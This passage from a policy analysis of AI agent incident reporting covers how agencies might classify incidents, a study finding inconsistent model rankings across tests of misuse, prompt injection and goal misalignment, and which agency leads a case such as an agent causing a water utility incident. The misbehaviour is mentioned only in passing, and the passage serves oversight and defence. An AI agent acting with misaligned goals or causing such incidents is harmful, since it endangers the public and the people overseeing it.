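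A government could measure this before adopting the design by having two agencies separately classify the same 50 past incidents. Where they often disagreed, it could clarify the definitions or merge values. But merging too many, for example into a single value for "unsafe agent", could hide weaknesses that need different controls. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four tests covering misuse, prompt injection and goal misalignment, and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models consistently (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). The tests also differed in method, which may explain part of the result.

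Victims often cannot identify the source, so forms should accept "unknown" as an answer. If officials pressed victims to fill in every field, victims would guess, and the statistics would look more complete than the evidence allowed.

Some risks do not fit an incident record. Passive loss of control, which MIT's repository also covers, may have no start date or single target, so a government would have to track it through surveys or regular reviews.

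Divided ownership is probably the most serious drawback. In the water case, the police could wait for the utility's logs while the utility waited for its supplier to explain the agent's behaviour. Each record therefore needs one lead agency with the authority to demand information from the other owners and set deadlines. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate would be a natural choice for attacks. The regulator of the affected industry might be better placed to lead on an agent error with no attacker, but an agency would have to take charge before anyone knew which kind of incident it was. The simplest rule would be for the Directorate to lead every case at first and hand it to the regulator if investigators ruled out an attack.
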